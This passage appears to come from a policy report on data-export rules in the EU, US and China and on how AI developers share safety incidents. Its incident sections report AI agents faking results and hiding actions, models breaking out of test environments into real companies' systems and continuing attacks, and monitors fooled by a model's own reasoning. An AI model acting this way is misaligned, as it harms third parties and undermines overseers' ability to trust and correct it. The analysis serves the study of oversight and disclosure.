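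noyb reads the Council's text as a narrowing of the definition all the same, and expects user IDs and internet addresses to fall regularly outside the law. Much depends on what counts as a reasonable way to identify somebody. A few ordinary facts can single out a participant in UK Biobank's nameless records, and as AI agents make such facts cheaper to collect, a file that was anonymous for a company when it arrived may not stay that way. The Council wants the EDPB to advise on techniques, and that advice would need frequent revision.

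### Parliament has not decided

The Council's position is not law, and the GDPR applies unchanged for now. noyb writes that the position passed with Germany's support, but Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Rudl's account is more specific. Germany could have supported the AI clause but opposed the package as a whole, since the objections Rudl describes concern cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

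Negotiations can begin only when Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members have submitted 1,840 amendments. Kaljurand, a social democrat, insists that the definition of personal data must stay as it is. A draft report seen by MLex in June would strengthen privacy protections and reverse some of the Commission's simplifications (*Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*). The industry committee's lead negotiator, Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party, used to run Meta's EU affairs office. Seven organisations asked for her removal over a possible conflict of interest. She denies any conflict, saying that she has followed the transparency rules and has no financial or personal stake.

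By noyb's count, most of the People's Party leans towards looser rules, the centre-left wants to keep the current rules, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. Parliament could therefore reject the clause or add stronger safeguards to it.

If it passes, opponents can ask the Court of Justice to annul it, as the court has done with EU laws on data retention and on transfers to the United States. Such cases take years. If the court annulled the clause, a developer that had relied on it in the meantime would have a model trained on data it had no right to use, and could reliably remove that data only by retraining the model.

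## The United States and China: limits on data leaving the country

A newer kind of American rule restricts data according to who will receive it, whereas most of the EU's rules depend on what a company wants to do with it. Since April 2025 the US Justice Department has barred Americans from selling large collections of sensitive personal data to buyers in China and five other countries, whatever the buyers plan to do with it. China has controlled data exports for longer, and most of its rules apply to every destination.

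### The Data Security Program

The Justice Department's Data Security Program is based on an executive order of February 2024 and a regulation of January 2025, eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025). It applies to six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The regulation applies once a collection passes a certain size, which varies with the type of data.

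| Type of data | Applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Related biological data, such as large-scale protein measurements | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

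Companies must add up everything they give the same foreign party over 12 months, so they can't avoid the rule by splitting a sale into small batches. Removing names or encrypting the file doesn't exempt the data. The rule covers any amount of location data from listed sensitive sites, and any amount of personal data that a seller markets as belonging to soldiers or government staff.

The rule covers four kinds of deal. It bans *data brokerage*, which means selling or licensing data to someone who didn't collect it from the people it describes. Contracts with suppliers, employees and investors are restricted, which means a company may sign them if it follows federal data security requirements. The rule bans all four kinds of deal for genomes and related biological data.

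The forbidden party can be the government of a country of concern or a *covered person*. Covered persons include companies based in such a country, foreign companies at least half owned by those companies or by that government, their employees abroad, and people who live mainly in a country of concern. A Chinese citizen living in Boston counts as an American for this purpose, unless the Justice Department has named them individually.

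### A hospital, an AI company and a Chinese investor

Suppose an American hospital wants to license the genomes of 4,000 patients to a company that trains AI models to predict cancer, and a venture fund in Shenzhen owns part of the company. The collection is far above the threshold of 100, so whether the hospital may license it depends on where the company is registered and how much control the fund has.

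| The AI company | Outcome |
|---|---|
| American and listed on a stock exchange; the fund owns 8 per cent, with no special rights | Allowed, because the investment is passive |
| American; the fund buys 20 per cent and a board seat | The investment is banned if the company holds the genomes |
| Singaporean; the fund owns 50 per cent | The licence is banned, because the company is a covered person |
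| Singaporean; the fund owns 20 per cent | Allowed if the contract forbids resale to the six countries |

In the second case, the rule doesn't cover the hospital's licence, because both parties are American. The problem is the fund's investment, because a board seat gives the fund some influence over the company. The Justice Department treats that influence as access to the data, even if the contract forbids the fund to look at it. It may also matter whether the company gets the data before or after the investment. In one of its examples, the department permits such an investment in a start-up that holds no sensitive data, but it doesn't address what happens if the start-up acquires some later.

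The last case shows a weakness in the rule, which is that only stakes in American companies and property count as investments. The hospital has 14 days to report any resale it learns of, but the Shenzhen fund could have a board seat at the Singaporean company, and perhaps see the genomes, without anyone breaking the rule, as long as nobody arranged the deal to evade it.

Ordinary health records would face looser limits. Records of 4,000 patients are below the threshold. If the American company held records of 15,000, it could still accept the fund's 20 per cent investment, provided it met the security requirements.

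The rule also covers some trained models. In another of the department's examples, an American subsidiary of a Chinese company trains a chatbot on bulk health data and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. If the subsidiary knows or should know that the chatbot can reproduce patients' records, the sale is illegal. UK Biobank has the same problem with models that researchers want to take off its platform, but the American rule at least makes the developer responsible for finding out what its model can reveal.

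The rule does not cover some research. An American scientist may exchange bulk genomic data with a Chinese co-author if neither receives money or any other benefit in return. This allows ordinary collaboration to continue, but genomic data reveals as much about a person when it is shared for free as when it is sold.

### A rule without cases

The rule has been fully in force since 6 October 2025, according to the law firm White & Case (2026), and the official text still had the original thresholds on 13 August 2026. A company that breaks the rule risks a civil penalty of $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Wilful violations can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

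The department has done little to enforce the programme. Lee Licata, who used to help run it, writes in *Closing the Front Door* (2026) that it has "largely remained inert" since the department published guidance in April 2025. In August 2026, Licata was still urging the department to bring its first civil cases. The administration's budget request for 2027 included no money for the programme, although the department had estimated that it needed about $15 million a year. Companies that want to comply are waiting for licences and legal opinions from an office that has lost many of its staff.

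Private lawyers have moved faster, even though the rule gives individuals no right to sue. Plaintiffs instead cite a breach of the rule as the wrongful act that other claims, such as wiretapping, require. National Law Review's *Looming Class Action Litigation Risk and DOJ's Bulk Sensitive Data Transfer Rule* traces this strategy to two class actions filed in September 2025. In a later suit, described by Mayer Brown (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Lenovo sent its Chinese parent the IP addresses and advertising identifiers of more than 100,000 Americans. If these suits succeed, they may make companies careful about website trackers, but they are unlikely to uncover a secret sale of genomes.

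### The ban on access to NIH databases

The Justice Department's rule exempts federally funded work, which includes much of American medical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of that research, has set its own limits. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), dated 2 April, barred institutions in the six countries from the agency's controlled-access databases with two days' notice. The ban applies to datasets of any size.

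The NIH's ban on access from China and five other countries covers 21 databases on subjects such as genetic variation, cancer and neurodegenerative disease, according to *Researchers from China and five other ‘countries of concern’ barred* (2025), a press report reposted by the University of Marburg. An NIH spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that projects already under way in those countries would end (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*). Thousands of Chinese scientists lost access to SEER, a registry that records cancer cases, treatment and survival for 48 per cent of the American population.

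Chinese researchers had relied heavily on American data. They made about 15 per cent of all visits to the databases of NIH's biotechnology information centre between 1989 and 2017, according to *Redefining Medical Publishing in the Artificial Intelligence Era*. In 2017 scientists in China co-authored nearly 7,000 papers that NIH helped fund, more than scientists in any other foreign country (*International Research Collaboration Supported by the U.S. National Institutes of Health*). These figures indicate how much research was exposed to the ban, but they don't measure how much the ban has stopped. One researcher quoted in Yicai's *US Access Ban to Biomedical Data to Hinder Innovative Intl Cooperation Projects* expected the overall effect to be limited.

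In *Data Blockades Obstruct Global Scientific Progress* (2025), an article in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, the Chinese genomics company BGI complains that it is unfair to bar Chinese scientists from some of the databases to which they contributed data. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tighter limits, implied that the exchange was never equal when it told NIH that Chinese companies such as BGI sell cheap genome sequencing abroad while helping to build a state-funded collection of genetic samples at home. Both complaints have some merit, since China also restricts foreigners' use of its genetic data.

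The ban is easy to administer because NIH needs to know only where an institution is. It can be evaded for the same reason, because a colleague elsewhere can lend a password, as happened before UK Biobank's records appeared on a Chinese marketplace. NIH has since set security standards for the databases, and in December 2025 it proposed revising its genomic data policy to fit the new rules (NIH, 2025).

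### China's export rules, and how it relaxed them

China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017 required operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, to store personal and "important" data inside the country. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, extended state control to all kinds of data. Under this law, officials grade data by how much harm a leak or misuse could do. "Core" data, which affects national security or the foundations of the economy, gets the strictest protection, followed by "important" data. The law also forbids giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official approval. A company that operates in both countries could therefore receive an American order under the CLOUD Act that Chinese law forbids it to obey.

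The most demanding route for exports is a *security assessment*. The exporter first reviews its own plan, including the purpose, the amount and sensitivity of the data, and the recipient's safeguards. It sends the review and its contract with the recipient to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The national office normally has 45 working days to decide, but can take longer over complicated cases. Smaller exports of personal data need only a certificate or a standard contract filed with the regulator.

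Foreign companies complained that the 2022 rules covered routine business and that nobody would tell them which data counted as "important". In March 2024 the regulator relaxed the rules considerably.

| Export | 2022 rules | Since March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Important data | Assessment | Assessment, but only if officials have identified the data as important |
| Ordinary personal data | Assessment from 100,000 people | Assessment above 1 million people, no filing below 100,000 |
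| Sensitive personal data | Assessment from 10,000 people | Assessment from 10,000 people |
| Data needed to book a hotel or manage staff abroad | No general exemption | Exempt |

The new thresholds count exports since the start of the current year, not the previous year as the old ones did. Operators of critical infrastructure still need an assessment for most exports of personal data. Free-trade zones may also publish lists of the data that needs approval and let companies there export the rest without it.

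China has separate, older rules for genetic data. In the 1990s, American teams collected samples in China to search for disease genes, and in 1997 the geneticist Tan Jiazhen wrote to President Jiang Zemin about it, according to Stanford Law School's *Geopolitics and Strategic Competition Behind U.S.-China Genomic Data Policies*. The first restrictions followed in 1998. The current regulation, from 2019, bars foreign organisations from collecting Chinese genetic samples themselves and requires them to work with a Chinese partner. Moreau (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, told a US congressional commission that China treats this data as a strategic national asset and that joint analysis with Western scientists has become increasingly difficult.

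China's government has also loosened these rules. Since July 2023, ordinary clinical records, scans and protein measurements have no longer counted as human genetic resources. Sending the genome sequences of more than 500 people out of the country still requires a security review. The rules haven't ended cooperation with the United States, which remained China's main foreign partner in projects with permits between 2021 and 2024, according to *Statistic tells*. However, many American companies now work through subsidiaries in China.

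### Building a national supply of data

China also spends public money to make data available at home. In 2018 its science ministry began to treat scientific data as a strategic resource, and the country now has 20 national scientific data centres. *Redefining Medical Publishing* reports that every project sponsored by the National Health Commission deposits its data. Deposited data can still be hard to use, and participants at the meeting the paper describes wanted a national alliance of disease databases because the existing ones were fragmented.

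China's 2023 rules for generative AI call for public platforms of training data. State-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai have released large Chinese text collections for anyone to download. The National Data Administration, also created in 2023, has set up data-labelling centres in seven cities. It counted more than 35,000 "high-quality datasets" in China by mid-2025, totalling over 400 petabytes. That is more than 40 times the size of Common Crawl's archive, but video and sensor readings take up far more space than text, so size is a poor guide to how well the data would train a language model.

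The programme combines quality control with censorship. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should sample each source before collecting it and reject it if more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful. Such a check might have kept some of the worst material out of LAION-5B. But the standard's list of harms starts with content that violates "core socialist values", so the same check also removes political criticism.

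### Protecting people from foreign surveillance

Governments give at least three reasons for limiting the data that leaves their countries: protecting people from foreign spies, keeping training data from a rival, and building domestic industry. A rule that serves one of these goals may do nothing for the others.

The risk of surveillance is the strongest argument for control. In April 2026 US Central Command confirmed that it had received reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch American personnel in the Persian Gulf, where US forces were fighting Iran. Licata also describes a 2023 experiment in which Duke University researchers posed as foreign buyers and legally bought records of nearly 30,000 American service members from data brokers. The records included home addresses, health conditions and financial details. At 12 to 32 cents each, they would have cost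 about $3,600 to $9,600 in total.

Licata argues that privacy law can't deal with this because it protects individuals' choices, while the danger comes from the data as a whole. A soldier who opts out is still at risk if most of the unit's phones reveal where it sleeps. Removing names doesn't help much either. In 2019 *The New York Times* used supposedly anonymous location data to follow a Secret Service agent closely enough to work out where the president had been.

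The argument is even stronger for genomes. A soldier can't replace a genome the way they can replace a phone. A genome also reveals facts about relatives, and future AI models may learn more from the same file than anyone can today. Once a foreign government has the file, nobody can get it back. Officials who wait for proof of harm will therefore act too late, and acting early disrupts little because the rule doesn't restrict most online shopping, payments or published data.

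There is much less evidence that the rule has reduced the flow of data. Thirty-three data brokers told California's authorities in their reports for 2025 that they had sold data to or shared it with governments or companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Some of these deals may have come before the rule took effect in April, or been too small for it to cover. But the brokers reported them on a routine form, which suggests they didn't expect much trouble.

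A ban on sales gives only partial protection, because data can also be stolen. American officials blamed Chinese hackers for taking government personnel records on about 22 million people, a theft discovered in 2015, and charged four Chinese military officers over the 2017 theft of data on about 145 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. A ban is still useful because stealing data takes more skill than buying it.

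China's rules similarly protect its citizens from foreign agencies, but not from their own government. In 2018 Apple moved Chinese customers' iCloud data to China, where a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government stores it. The move made it easier for Chinese police to obtain the data and harder for American courts to do so.

### Keeping training data from a rival

The Justice Department also wants to stop rivals from using American data to develop AI, and its *Data Security* calls the rules "effectively export controls". In one of its examples, a self-driving car company may not license its cars' location records to a Chinese parent company that wants them for AI. Such limits could work for data that few others can collect. For example, a Chinese developer can't easily replace medical records from a population as varied as America's.

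The US rule can't do much to limit Chinese language models, because it excludes data that is already public. The Chinese company DeepSeek used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to build a 120-billion-token collection of mathematical text for a 2024 model. An effective ban would have to close such archives to everyone, including the researchers who use them to find poisoned or abusive material.

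Data can also leave the country as model outputs. In *distillation*, a developer sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce them. If *x* is a question and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the tokens of the answer, training adjusts the new model to reduce −Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁), which is large when the new model assigns the answer a low probability. Two million answers of 2,000 tokens each would come to 4 billion tokens, about one nine-thousandth of the text that Qwen3 8B was trained on. A developer could collect that much through ordinary accounts, and the answers are valuable because the strong model has already solved the problems. A worked solution in algebra contains no personal data, so the Data Security Program doesn't apply.

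On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), an American official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have been catching up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

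The second view fits better with what Chinese companies have published about their training methods and data. But neither side has released a comparison of how similar models perform when trained with and without the American answers, which would settle the question. Distillation also happens in the other direction, since Ai2 used output from Alibaba's Qwen to train Olmo.

Developers can limit distillation by checking customers' identities and watching for unusual patterns of questions. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred companies majority-owned by entities in China or certain other countries, using an ownership test similar to the Justice Department's. The agencies made their accusations a year later. Some of the distillation may have happened before the ban, but companies could also evade it by renting accounts through an intermediary.

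### Building domestic industry

Limits on data leaving a country can create work for local companies. China's genetic rules require foreign drug makers to find Chinese partners, and the Chinese genomics company BGI has helped to run the state's National GeneBank. *When genomics meets geopolitics* describes how BGI is now adapting to other countries' wishes to keep genetic data at home. For instance, it is funding a joint venture in Bangkok that sequences genomes within Thailand's health system, an arrangement that can spread the technology while the data stays in the country.

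The benefit to the wider economy is less clear. *How Barriers to Cross-Border Data Flows Are Spreading Globally* (Nigel Cory and Luke Dascoli, 2021) estimates that a one-point rise on its index of data restrictions cuts a country's trade output by 7 per cent and its productivity by 2.9 per cent over five years. Cory and Dascoli's employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, receives money from technology companies that oppose such restrictions. Countries that restrict data also differ in other ways that affect trade, so the figures are rough. China's decision to relax its own rules in 2024 is more persuasive evidence against such a gain, because its government had good reason to keep the rules if they were helping.

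The record of China's AI companies does little to support limits on data exports either. They grew in a market that keeps out foreign competitors, but they trained their models on text from both inside and outside China. The public text collections and labelling centres would help them just as much without export limits.

The American government opposes data localisation by other countries, as Secretary of State Rubio's February cable showed. International Business Times' *The U.S.'s Reach Into Foreign Data is Facing Pushback* (2026) reported on 30 November that his instructions to diplomats cover foreign cloud rules that could cause American companies to lose contracts. The Data Security Program doesn't quite contradict this position, because it lets American companies store their data in almost any country and its stated purpose is security. But a European government that fears American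 surveillance can make Licata's argument in almost the same words.

### What divided data costs

Divided data harms medical AI most directly, because a model that works well for one population may fail for another. If a developer tests a diagnostic model on *n* patients from one group and finds no dangerous errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. A developer who can't get Chinese records may have only 300 Chinese patients to test on, too few to rule out a dangerous error in one of every hundred cases. A test on 30,000 with no dangerous errors would lower the limit to one in ten thousand.

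The China Kadoorie Biobank, a joint project of British and Chinese scientists, follows half a million Chinese adults and would complement UK Biobank, whose participants are nearly all white. But Chinese regulations prevent the free sharing of participants' genetic data, according to *Natural selection exerted by historical coronavirus epidemic(s)*, a study that compared the two biobanks. Outsiders have to collaborate with the project's own researchers or use a secure platform that was due in late 2025. Such a platform can make these limits less restrictive, since a developer can send a model to the data and take away only the error rates. This works only if both governments allow the model and the results to cross the border.

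Suspicion can also discourage research that the rules still allow. In 2018 the NIH began investigating American scientists for undisclosed ties to China. Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues (2024) found in *The impact of US-China tensions on US science* that, after the investigations began, scientists who had worked with Chinese partners produced less-cited research than those who had worked with partners in other countries. The study covers the years before the data bans, so it can't measure their effect, but it suggests that counting only blocked downloads would understate the damage.

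There is much less evidence about joint work on AI safety. The Data Security Program probably won't prevent most of this work, because test questions for dangerous abilities rarely contain bulk personal data. The program also excludes data on pathogens found in human samples, and exempts transfers required by the International Health Regulations, the treaty under which countries report outbreaks. Limits on access to models may be a bigger obstacle. If an American developer blocks Chinese accounts to prevent distillation, it also blocks Chinese researchers who want to test its model for dangerous behaviour, unless it makes a separate arrangement for them.

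## AI incidents and test data: what developers share about safety

An American developer that lets Chinese researchers test its model still keeps most of what it knows about the model private, including logs of earlier tests, notes from staff who saw the model misbehave, and records of customers who tried to misuse it. American and European researchers rarely see these either. Stanford's team could audit LAION-5B without permission because the links were public, but only the developer can search its own logs.

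Developers could share three kinds of safety information. An *incident report* describes something that has already gone wrong, such as a model breaking into a real company's computers. *Threat and vulnerability information* warns others of something that could go wrong, such as a new way around a model's safeguards. The third kind, test questions and usage logs, can be used to measure how models behave. Each kind should go to different people. A regulator should see incident reports, while details of an unfixed weakness should go only to people who can fix it. Test questions lose their value once a model has been trained on them.

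### Public lists built from the news

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, is a public collection of cases in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a case, usually by linking to a news article, and editors decide whether to add it. They group all the articles about one event under one number so that researchers can count events rather than articles. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, also public and launched in 2023, uses software to scan news sites around the world for similar cases and separate them into *incidents*, in which harm occurred, and *hazards*, in which it could have.

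Both lists depend on the press, so a rise in their counts may mean that AI is doing more harm or that more journalists are writing about it. The people who run the lists also have no power to demand a company's logs.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave non-public information to METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results or hiding what they had done. Newspapers would seldom hear of such incidents unless the companies chose to publish them.

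### Six companies and a private channel

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit supported by the AI industry. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about three subjects: weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and poisoned training data; threats from people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them; and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which members may use the information they receive, all related to safety or security.

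The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. In May the Forum added that this had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It gave no examples or numbers, so outsiders cannot judge how much members benefit, though the benefit may well be large. In Ostrom's terms, this commons has clear boundaries and rules of use, but outsiders cannot see how members monitor it.

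It also leaves out important developers. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, still counted six members when he testified to Congress in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole (2026)). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and all Chinese developers were missing. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies and is exploring how to share with governments.

Some companies also publish their own reports of AI misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. Anyone can read the case studies, but Anthropic chooses which ones to include.

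### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law defines four kinds of incident:

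- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

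The reports are exempt from public records requests. The Office will publish anonymised summaries once a year starting in 2027, so the public does not yet know how many reports it has received. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Congress could override both laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules.

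The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed and Meta refused to sign, gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. They send a first report with what they know, then updates, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. A similar duty for high-risk systems will have little practical effect until the postponed rules for those systems apply.

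| Channel | Who reports | What they report | How fast | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Alleged harms and near misses | No deadline | Everyone |
| OECD monitor | Software that scans the news | Incidents and hazards | After press coverage | Everyone |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six companies | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities | No published deadline | Member companies |
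| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Officials; the public gets a yearly summary |
| EU duty for general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code | The AI Office and national authorities |

### Four break-ins, and who found out when

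On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a second post in September give the order of events.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned | What they learned | From whom |
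|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | The public, including Anthropic | OpenAI's models had entered Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic | Its own models had entered three organisations' systems | Its test logs |
| 27 July | Irregular, the company that built the tests, and two of the three organisations | Anthropic's models had broken in | Anthropic |
| 30 July | The public | The three incidents | Anthropic |
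| August | Anthropic | A fourth incident, from January | Logs it was collecting for METR |
| 9 September | The public | The fourth incident, and a new explanation of the others | Anthropic |

All four incidents happened during exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of text on a practice network. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published harmful software in a public registry. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the fourth case, the model had accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried eight times to abandon it before attacking a stranger's machine, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent*.

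Anthropic published its findings a week after it started looking, but the first three incidents dated back as far as April, and the fourth went unnoticed for about seven months. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected the break-ins, and Irregular did not know that its test machines were online. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so it does not make developers search their logs.

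Anthropic says it began its review in response to OpenAI's public post, though both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum and may also have exchanged details privately. The Forum's private sharing agreement does not clearly cover such a case, because a badly configured test is neither an attack on a model nor a new ability. Other companies using the same contractor would still want to know about it.

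None of the four incidents seems to meet SB 53's definition, because nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to evade oversight. The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches is a closer match, though people could disagree about which breaches are serious. The July post says Anthropic notified Irregular, the affected organisations and the software registry, but doesn't mention a regulator.

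What the public learns about AI incidents therefore still depends largely on companies' willingness to disclose them. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, which OpenAI had chosen not to disclose until then (The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*). Outside testers can also report incidents. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that one of Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions during tests in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)).

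### The first explanation was wrong

In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. The models had mostly written in their reasoning that everything they saw was part of a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted this. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed.

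Anthropic's researchers later used *resampling*, in which they restarted a model from a chosen point in the log, changed the evidence, and checked whether it acted differently. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the harmful software, hardly changed its behaviour when they strengthened the evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier part of the log were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned its way towards the answer that let it finish its task, and had been reckless about possible harm.

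Resampling also weakened the July post's most reassuring finding, that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself after identifying its target as real. In most reruns, it continued attacking. Anthropic also tested its new monitors on the logs. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's conclusion that the systems were simulated.

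Readers of the July post could reasonably have concluded that the main remedy was to disconnect test machines from the internet. According to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whose list of criticisms thezvi reproduces, Anthropic gave Congress a similar account in a letter that it later walked back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

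Publishing in July was still the right decision, because other developers could begin checking their own tests immediately. A first report followed by a fuller one, as in the EU code, allows for early mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reports will be unreliable if deadlines assume the investigation is already finished. But Anthropic corrected itself only because it had kept complete logs and could rerun its models, and an outsider with only the July post could not have checked the logs or rerun the models. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 log so that others can check its analysis of that case.

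### What METR may read and what it may print

Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR's investigators can read logs from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information with them. METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic indicate how useful such access is.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. METR had received the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave much less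 credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Someone who read only the public version would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring, even if every sentence in it was true. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was also limited, because they relied entirely on the internal report and saw only the examples Anthropic had put in it. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. For an earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions and shown METR five passages missing from the public version.

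METR had much deeper access for an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. As a result, METR could publish much less of what it wrote than when it read only a single report and could publish everything. Its contract did allow it to state that redactions had occurred and which findings depended on redacted material.

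Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and would be "a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a good reason to withhold research methods, but a weaker one to withhold examples of monitors that failed, because competitors who learned from those examples would mostly become safer.

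Another argument for keeping such examples private is that future models may read them. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic left out some details to keep them out of search indexes and training data. A model that has learned which behaviour its monitors miss could be harder to monitor. If Anthropic shares those details with METR or a regulator on a secure platform, they stay out of training data and someone outside the company can still judge them.

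### Test questions that models have already read

Test questions can also leak into training data and inflate a model's score. If a model can really answer a share *p* of a test's questions and has memorised the leaked answers to a share *c*, it will score about *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. If *p* is 50 per cent and *c* is 30 per cent, the score is 65 per cent, and the model may rank above a better one that never saw the questions. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues tested for this effect by writing about 1,200 new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public test. Several families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models showed little sign of the effect.

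Leaks do more damage to safety tests than to other tests. A question that checks whether a model will help with a weapon may itself contain dangerous information, and a model that has read about a test of honesty may recognise the test and behave well only during it. Many test makers add a *canary string*, a unique code that developers can search for when they filter training data, but it fails if someone copies the questions without the code. In 2025 Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 repeated details from the invented scenarios in a published experiment on deceptive models. Copies of the experiment's transcripts had entered its training data without the canary string.

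In December 2024, MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, released AILuminate, a benchmark that tests how chatbots respond to prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. MLCommons wrote 24,000 prompts and kept half of them hidden. Developers can use the other half for practice, and the public can download a sample of 1,200. MLCommons runs the hidden prompts itself and uses a group of evaluator models, which it also keeps from developers, to identify responses that break its rules.

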